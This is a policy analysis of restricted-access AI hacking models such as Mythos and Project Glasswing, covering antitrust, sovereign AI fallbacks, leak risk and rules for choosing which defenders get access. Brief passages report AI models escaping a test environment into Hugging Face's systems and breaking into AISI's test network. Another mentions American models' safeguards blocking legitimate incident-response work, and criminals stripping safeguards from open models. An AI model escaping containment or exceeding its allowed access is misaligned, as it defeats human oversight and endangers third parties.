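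High running costs are a weaker defence. Anthropic could hardly give free credits to everyone, since it lost more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Peterson. But its losses don't explain why it refused companies that were willing to pay $125 per million tokens. A shortage of computing capacity would explain the refusals better, since a few large companies searching all their code could use a great deal of it.

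Excluded firms can catch up if Anthropic publishes what it learns, but the gap may grow if members share lessons only with each other. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, notes that openness helps answer accusations of arbitrary exclusion, but that full details of a model and its training could help attackers build their own. Anthropic could have published its admission rules in April without revealing those details.

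### What regulators have said

No competition complaint, investigation or regulator's statement about Glasswing is publicly known. This doesn't prove that the programme is legal, especially since excluded firms still hoped for access, which gave them a reason not to sue the company that could grant it.

American officials have mostly discussed AI companies' broader request for an exemption from competition law, which would let the companies agree to slow down development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity in September. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed the idea in October as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Glasswing involves no known agreement to slow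 development, so these remarks show officials' suspicion of the large AI companies more than their view of early access.

Specialists disagree about whether security cooperation needs more legal protection. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

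The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Singh suggests a quicker step: Anthropic could describe Glasswing to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together on protective equipment. A letter could set limits on what members share and how long their access stays exclusive, but it would not prevent the department from suing later.

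## What can other countries do to depend less on American access?

Most countries cannot afford to train a model as good as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but many can make a sudden loss of American access less harmful. A government can run a strong open-weight model on its own computers for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody abroad can switch it off. The government would still need American chips, and the best open-weight models come from China.

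The table lists the main options from cheapest to most expensive. Most of the costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski. They give few dates, so the times are rough estimates based on similar projects.

| Option | Cost | Time needed | Risk it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better basic security | Varies widely, usually far less than buying AI chips | Weeks for urgent patches, years to replace old systems | Attacks through known flaws and weak passwords | Foreign companies still have to repair their own products |
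| Staff who can test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | One to three years | Trusting a weak or unsafe model | Developers decide who can test closed models |
| Open-weight models on national computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months in an existing data centre, longer in a new one | Losing a foreign service overnight, or sending it secret code | American chips and mostly Chinese models |
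| Sharing computers with other states | Billions of dollars, split between members | Several years | Too little computing power at home | American chips and the partners' goodwill |
| Training a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Many years, with no certainty of catching up | Needing anyone else's model | Foreign chips and chip-making machines |

### Two countries have most of the computing power

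About 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure comes from a June 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, so it excludes computing power added since then.

The index tracks sovereign AI projects, in which a government pays for its own data centres, models or training data. It listed 139 of them in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, and 185 after an update in August. In April about 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, the figure Woodward and Rogoyski give, but the share has since fallen to about 63 per cent. An American company is involved in four fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects. The true share is probably higher because some projects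 don't name their suppliers.

A new national data centre can replace dependence on an American cloud company with dependence on an American chip maker. This still helps, because installed chips keep working if the US government stops further sales, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Mythos 5 within hours of the June order.

### Basic security and people who can test models

A country without Mythos can benefit from the flaws that Glasswing members find if it installs patches quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a pound spent protecting infrastructure to buy more security today than a pound spent training a model. They point out that attackers using AI have mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that a full attempt by a model at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65.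 It also found that such attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

The case for relying on basic security has weakened since August, when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI did not yet create a way into systems where it was sound. Two OpenAI models have now broken into AISI's better-protected Zero Energy network, although good monitoring, which the network lacked, might have stopped them. Better patching also doesn't fix undiscovered flaws in a country's own tax or payment software.

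A team to test AI models costs tens of millions of dollars a year. It can tell a government whether a free model is good enough for a task, or whether a new closed model calls for an urgent defence effort. But it can test closed models only with the developer's agreement, and even Britain's AISI reportedly still had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

A small state could share a team with its neighbours or rely on AISI's published results. Recruiting may also have become easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

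### Running open-weight models at home

Downloading a large model is easy, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, a 64-chip system would cost about $2 million to $3 million. It would use roughly 100 kilowatts of power. One system could not serve a whole government, but $100 million would buy the hardware for at least 30. Adapting a model to a national language or a specialist field costs a few million dollars more.

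A richer country can expand its computing capacity quickly. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in a year, and the government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws only about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a single cluster used to train frontier models.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the model's weights themselves and regularly practise switching to it. The US government gave its national security agencies similar advice in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which tells them to use models from diverse suppliers.

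Even a weaker fallback model can preserve most of the protection, so having some strong model can matter more than having the best one. The simple model of the race between defenders and attackers illustrates this with invented rates. Once attackers have a model similar to Mythos, a firm with a Mythos-class model finds 62.5 per cent of undiscovered flaws before they do, and a firm without one finds 25 per cent first. A firm whose fallback finds flaws a fifth more slowly than the American model would still find 57 per cent first.

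An open-weight model can also help with work that American models refuse. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

### Weaknesses of the fallback

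Defenders who rely only on open-weight models never have better models than attackers, who can download the same ones. Open-weight models also trail the best closed models at hacking tasks, by four to seven months according to UK AISI's July estimate.

Criminals can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Its joint report with the House's China committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Refusing to use Chinese models does not protect a country from such attacks, because criminals will use them anyway.

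Running a model domestically keeps secret code away from its developer, but it does not remove tendencies the model learned in training. Just Security noted that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. A ministry that uses a Chinese model to write patches therefore needs people who can check them.

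Other countries may also find it harder to get new versions of Chinese models. Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

American measures are already slowing the Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. At one release a year, its newest model would be six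 months old on average, up from three.

Other open-weight models are available but weaker. According to CNAS, 14 of the 25 national model projects that name the model they built on used Meta's Llama. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reported that Chinese models were largely absent from such projects before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

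### The July dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, was much cheaper than comparable American models, and within days parts of the Trump administration were again considering limits on Chinese AI. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) listed ideas that officials had discussed the year before:

- putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it
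- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all of these efforts, but some of them had since left the government.

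Supporters of open models responded quickly. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking that safeguards depend on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Several of these companies had access to Mythos, so being left out cannot fully explain their position. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in open models, because running them requires chips.

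According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials that week. Both companies also had a commercial interest, since free models compete with the ones they sell. David Sacks, who still advises the White House from outside, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder reported that OpenAI said open and closed models both had a role.

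The White House then defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for large-scale copying (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The voluntary framework of August left open models alone, and by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Pressure for action continues, and the House committees' November report calls for stronger defences and penalties for illicit copying.

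Adding a company to the US Entity List might achieve less than either side expected. Z.ai is already on the list, but the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both used its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and they can download a published model without sending the company anything. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before it can be sold.

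An American ban on Chinese models would not bind a ministry in Jakarta, but it could stop American cloud services and download sites from offering the models, and many foreigners get them there. A ministry that had already stored the weights on its own computers could keep using them.

### Sharing computers with other states

On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its member states would pay about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion of this had been committed at the time, and the chips will still be American.

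Divided equally among the seven sites, €30 billion is about $4.9 billion each, close to the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's price range for a cluster of this size. The budget is therefore plausible if the private money arrives. Together, the sites would have about 700,000 chips. Colossus 2, a single American data centre, has about 550,000, and its owner plans to reach one million.

*EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI centres. Running the sites will also be expensive, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. In November the Commission received a further blueprint for closing the gap. *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) linked it to a €500 billion effort, but the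 blueprint does not itself provide the money.

Sharing also makes countries dependent on their partners. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to the system's secure government signal after leaving the EU. Countries that share a data centre would need to agree in advance who gets priority in a crisis and what happens if a member leaves.

### Japan, India and the Gulf states

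The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the sovereign AI investment in CNAS's index. The index counts announced plans as well as money already spent, so its totals overstate actual spending.

The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models, named Falcon, and an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion and is taking a similar approach. Both countries are buying a lot of computing power but are also becoming more dependent on good relations with Washington.

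Japan takes a more selective approach, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as paying for domestic models and computers as a fallback while continuing to use foreign suppliers. This costs less than trying to replace those suppliers, but the fallback helps only if companies are ready to switch to it.

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. It focuses on applying AI, for example with Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for services such as health and education. These models meet needs that American developers may neglect, but they cannot replace Mythos for finding software flaws. One of India's new supercomputers relies on American chips and money from the UAE.

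### Training a frontier model

A single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw on Epoch AI's estimates. The cost has multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, depending on the period measured. If that continued, a country that budgeted $1 billion for a run in 2027 would need $6 billion to $12 billion to compete in 2029. Growth may slow as power and data run short. But the country would also need thousands of chips for experiments, and it would have to hire researchers whom the leading companies pay very highly.

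Training a less advanced model is much cheaper. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch on up to 1,536 NVIDIA chips in about 73 days. Even at $7.19 per chip per hour, the late-November rental price of a newer NVIDIA chip, that run would have cost at most about $19 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country that waits two years could match one of today's models with an eighth of the computing power, but by then much better open-weight models would probably be free. The main reason to train a national model is to know exactly what went into it. Switzerland trained such a model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models, according to CNAS.

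Even the United States relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries with such strengths use them to bargain for guaranteed access to models.

### China's own route

China is the only other country with developers close to the frontier, and Anthropic's ban left Chinese companies little choice but to use domestic models. Mosk notes that these companies could search their products for flaws with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the security company Qihoo. The number of published flaws in their products did not surge as it did for the Glasswing firms, but the best of these models came out only towards the end of the study.

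Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August resembled Glasswing on a much shorter timescale. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that this was apparently the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and had already reported flaws in Linux and in Apache projects. American companies use this software too, so they benefit from Z.ai's search for flaws, just as Chinese companies benefit from Anthropic's.

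The Chinese state plays a much larger part in handling security flaws than the American government does. Rules introduced in 2021 require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and forbid researchers to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the tool's developers.

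The two-day rule can help officials protect Chinese networks before a patch exists. It also gives the state a supply of unpatched flaws that its hackers could use, and AI could make that supply much larger by helping Chinese companies find more flaws. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but US law does not generally require companies to report every flaw to the government. A foreign hospital with Chinese network equipment has reason to worry about the rule even if it doesn't use Chinese AI.

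The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that Chinese developers, too, still rely on American chips in overseas data centres and, to some extent, on the outputs of American models.

### Encryption and GPS

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use stronger 128-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days. By 2000, the US government had largely dropped the controls.

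A few programmers could rebuild an encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can rebuild Mythos without its weights or a very large amount of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that controls can do harm for years before they fail. In 2015, after the export policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption made for export. This exposed American users as well.

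GPS is a better guide to how allies react to depending on American technology. The American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. European governments still approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002 because the United States could cut off their access to GPS. Russia restored its own system, and China built one. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

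Woodward and Rogoyski consider the parallel between Galileo and AI close. It explains why friendly countries want alternatives, but gives less reason to expect them to succeed. Galileo began its first services in 2016, 14 years after its approval, and was still useful because satellite navigation had changed slowly. An AI model that arrived 14 years late would be useless, and even one two years late would probably be worse than models available to download for free.

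## Who should get early access, and who should decide?

A developer can justify limiting a new hacking model to a small group while attackers have nothing as good, but the justification weakens once attackers catch up. Even before then, choosing members by how many users they have can exclude the operator of a small country's only electricity grid. It is harder to settle who should decide, because neither Anthropic nor the US government answers to most of the people whose systems are at risk.

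### A small group, wide access or a licence

Anthropic wants to start with a few organisations and admit more as its safeguards against misuse improve. In June, it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But in the spring, according to CEPA, the White House opposed giving Mythos to anyone beyond the first group.

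Many security specialists wanted defenders to have strong models sooner. After the June order that shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the Trump administration to reverse it. Executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the letter had nearly 150 signatures within days. The signatories argued that attackers could get similar help from other models, including Chinese ones, so the ban mostly hurt people who obey the law.

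Stamos gave the example of a proof of concept, a short program that shows a flaw is real. An attacker can build on it, but a security team needs it to understand what to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn such programs into complete automated attacks. The letter asked the government to lift the ban. Lifting it would have returned Mythos 5 to vetted users and Fable 5 to the public. The letter is therefore good support for selling a strong model with safeguards, but much weaker support for selling Mythos to everyone.

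A third approach is to require a government licence. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The best argument for licensing is that a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. Just Security expressed relief that Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back, but alarm that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill rather than on law.

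Governments also know things that developers don't. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that US agencies have secret intelligence about threats and understand better which systems their work depends on. They therefore argue for a larger government role in choosing and equipping defenders. This role does not require the government to license every model.

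### Access agreed in advance

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allied countries negotiate access before the next crisis, much as they do for energy and defence supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before doing so and offer remedies if it cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski also want developers to build schemes that keep models available to allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when other customers lose access. In June, such a scheme could have let the Bank of England keep using a model after the general public lost access to it.

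The idea draws on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank that in 2025 proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who can use which AI abilities. Under its proposal, developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, offer more dangerous ones to vetted defenders and limit the most dangerous to a select few, always including some defenders. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* adds that governments can help by evaluating AI systems' hacking abilities.

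Project Glasswing closely resembles one part of this plan. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that the 2025 report suggested a small coalition of organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became launch partners. But they argue that restricting a model only gives defenders more time. Someone still has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the model into tools they can use, and get the tools to them.

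### Misuse and leaks

According to Just Security, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos in spring 2026. Keeping the group small probably made leaks less likely but did not prevent them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that a restricted model is a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner.

Suppose each organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance per year, a rate invented for illustration, of letting an outsider use its account. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 63 per cent with 200. With 5,000, a leak is almost certain. Any programme with thousands of members has to assume that some outsiders will gain access.

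The damage depends on what the outsider can do. Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but a thief who copied the model's weights could keep using them. Limits on each account also reduce the damage, so a leak from Anthropic's Defense level should do less harm than one from its Specialized level.

The case for limiting access to a small group also depends on the model's age. Attackers can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a stolen Mythos 5 account would now give them little extra help with attacks on networks. The case is stronger for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version, which the company offers only to vetted organisations. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly predicts that controlled access in general will provide extra time but will not last.

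A licensing system could catch a weak safeguard before release if the government's testers were good enough. It would do nothing about stolen passwords, and an American licence would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

Giving allied agencies access by agreement creates a different risk. An agency that uses Mythos to find a software flaw could keep the flaw secret for spying, leaving everyone else exposed. Some of these agencies work closely with government hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. An access agreement could reduce this risk by requiring agencies to report any flaws they find to the software's maker.

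### How much important software would each approach cover?

A small group can cover a lot of software if its members make widely used products. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, according to CyberScoop. But Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of users would need such tools. Glasswing also leaves a gap in coverage of software that governments write for themselves, even in the United States, where Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to run a parallel search of their own code.

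The members abroad were also concentrated in a few places. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list from the Financial Times, which cited a person familiar with the June expansion. The list includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one that is not rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list may be incomplete, because it has 15 countries and Anthropic spoke of more than 15.

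Wide access would cover the most software in principle, but many organisations could not use it. Ee and Kraprayoon write that organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities run critical systems but have old equipment and too few security staff. They add that security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied group of customers. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also supports wide use, combined with vetting, quick decisions about which flaws matter most and an effective way to fix them.

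Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million it produces, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. At that price, a water company can probably afford to search its software for flaws more easily than it can hire someone to deal with them. The R Street Institute argues that ranking users by access isn't the best strategy, because defenders still have to find and patch flaws whatever tools they have. This is a good reason to fund repairs as well as access.

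An agreement with allied agencies and infrastructure operators would cover much of what Glasswing missed, such as national payment systems and electricity grids. It would work best alongside a group of software makers, because a grid operator usually cannot fix the software it buys.

### Speed

A developer can start a small programme very quickly, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but most security teams had to wait six months for rules under which they could apply to join.

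Licensing could be slower still. The US drug regulator aims to decide on priority medicines within about six months and on others within about ten. A six-month review of Mythos 5 would have outlasted the model's five-month lead over open-weight models in network attacks. To avoid this, the government could let defenders use a model during the review, but it would still have to choose which defenders.

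An access agreement takes a long time to negotiate, but one that covers future models could save time with each new release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed about 15 weeks to get access, and its terms covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate agreements that include future models, so that agencies and infrastructure operators keep their access as the technology improves. Other governments could ask for the same.

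### Accountability to people abroad

A hospital in Kenya has no say in who sits on Anthropic's board or who serves as US Commerce Secretary, and it has no obvious way to challenge either if they refuse it a model. Anthropic also has commercial reasons for its choices. Axios pointed out that selective access lets developers make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from most people.

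Government control makes these decisions more accountable to Americans, but not to people in other countries. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls, he said Anthropic had agreed to work with the US government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. Foreign governments had no part in that arrangement. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use claims about AI risk as political leverage over companies, and concludes that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run.

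Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained in June that no rules described how the government could switch a model off. It supports government oversight if someone can review the decisions. Foreign applicants would also benefit from reviewable decisions, starting with a published standard and a written reason for any refusal. Anthropic published criteria in October, but no independent body is known to hear appeals from organisations the company rejects.

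Wide access partly avoids the problem because it leaves fewer refusals to justify. The agreements Woodward and Rogoyski propose would give allied governments a say and a remedy, but countries outside the alliance, such as Kenya or Indonesia, would still depend on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that those countries could negotiate as a group.

### The 100-million figure as a rule

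In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic has not said that organisations below this figure cannot join, but treating the figure as a strict minimum shows what happens when a developer selects members by the total number of people affected.

In a country of 10 million people with one electricity grid and no power lines to its neighbours, a successful attack could cut off everyone, yet it would affect only a tenth of the 100 million people required. The grid's operator could never qualify, however badly it needed the model or however well it protected its account. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people, and Anthropic does not serve two of them, China and Russia. The German, British and French grid operators would also fail if only customers in their own countries counted.

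Under a second rule, an organisation would qualify if an attack on it could affect at least half the people in any one country. The table applies both rules to three invented organisations.

| Organisation | People an attack could affect | Largest share of one country | 100-million rule | Half-of-a-country rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker with customers in many countries | 150 million | 5% | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
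| Only grid in a country of 10 million | 10 million | 100% | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| Electricity company in a country of 340 million | 20 million | 6% | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

Ee and Kraprayoon describe the two ideas behind these rules as choosing by reach and choosing by consequences. Reach is a sensible measure for a software maker, since one repair can protect all its customers, but a poor one for an operator with programs and settings that no other company uses.

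The share rule awkwardly excludes the company in the last row, even though an attack on it would affect 20 million people, twice as many as an attack on the small country's grid. One defence of the rule is that a large country can send engineers and equipment from the regions that still have power, while a country that has lost its whole grid has to wait for help from abroad. That justifies giving the small country some priority, but not disregarding the 20 million people.

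A better rule would admit organisations that pass either test and allow for cases like the electricity company. It would also need to set a minimum size, because otherwise the grid of an island with 10,000 people would rank equally with one serving 10 million. The number of organisations would be manageable, since five essential services in each of 190 countries would come to 950. That is nearly five times as many as Glasswing had in June, but less than one per cent of the hundreds of thousands Anthropic expects to need such tools.

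Repair time also matters. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a well-protected grid may recover within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. If 10 million people lose power for six hours, they lose 2.5 million person-days of power. If one million people lose clean water for ten days, they lose 10 million person-days of clean water. A selection rule that counted only the number of people affected would put the grid first, even though the attack on the water plant might do more harm.

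Sweden, with about 10.6 million people, and New Zealand, with about 5 million, were both on the reported list of June countries. Either their members make products with many users abroad, or Anthropic made exceptions. Anthropic does not publish its estimates for individual members, so applicants cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### Scanning on request

An organisation that fails the test, or cannot protect such a powerful model, can still ask someone else to run it on its behalf. Claude Security already offers this and now uses Mythos 5.2. When the service moved to Mythos 5 in August, Anthropic said companies on its Enterprise plan could scan code they owned at the normal token price. A person has to approve each patch the service suggests.

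The small country's grid operator could use this service for its own programs if Anthropic accepted it as a customer. But it would have to send its code to an American company, and it could not scan a supplier's closed software without owning the code. It would also lose the service if the US government banned it, as the government did with other uses of Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic was also working with security companies in August to put Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. Users might receive an alert or a patch but could not ask the model for an exploit. This approach could reach organisations with no staff to run a search, although it was still at an early stage when Anthropic announced it.

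For even more dangerous models, IAPS proposed in 2025 that a government or another trusted operator keep the model to itself and carry out test attacks for organisations that ask. A group of small countries could run such a service together instead of each obtaining its own access. They would need either a developer's permission or a strong open-weight model. The operator would also hold a list of its members' weaknesses, which would make it a target.

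### Shared findings and help with repairs

Anthropic reports open-source flaws to maintainers, and in June it also offered trusted security teams the tools it had developed to help Glasswing members search faster. People without Mythos can use these tools to organise their own searches, but a bank outside Glasswing cannot use them to learn what a member found in a similar private system.

The company is also funding repairs through its Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, which offers $35 million in credits for patching open-source flaws, automating that work and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. The fund was due to start with a few large pilot grants. TNW (2026) linked it to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic also supports two coordinated repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle.

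At the current price of Mythos 5.2, $35 million in credits would buy 875 billion tokens of output, but credits can't pay a volunteer to read the reports, which is often the slowest part of the work. Cash for maintainers might therefore achieve more per dollar than credits, but Anthropic's direct gifts to open-source security organisations under Glasswing came to only $4 million.

Organisations that run critical systems need a different kind of help. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, including realistic copies of hospital systems for safe testing. Ee and Kraprayoon also propose government funding for engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities until the tools are in use. They want to extend this support to allied countries, where access to a model would achieve little without it.

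### Early notice through national response teams

Most countries have a national response team that warns organisations about computer attacks and helps them recover. These teams already pass on public information. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, which told local organisations about the August programmes and how to apply. The notice was useful, but anyone could have read the same news on Anthropic's website.

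European teams also receive some information before the public does. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty applies only after attacks have started, so it does not cover a flaw that Mythos has found but no attacker is known to have used.

No public scheme appears to give national teams regular advance notice of what Glasswing members find. A software maker could give such notice without revealing the flaws by telling the teams which product will get an urgent patch and when. A grid operator could then have engineers ready and plan a shutdown. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave the public this kind of notice in October 2022, a week before releasing an important fix.

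Attackers can learn where to look even from a notice without details, and sending it to nearly 200 countries would make a leak likely. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws became public early although far fewer organisations knew about them. Sending the notice only a few days ahead, with just the product, date and urgency, would limit the damage from a leak. When the patch came out, the teams could also give operators that cannot install it at once temporary measures, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet.
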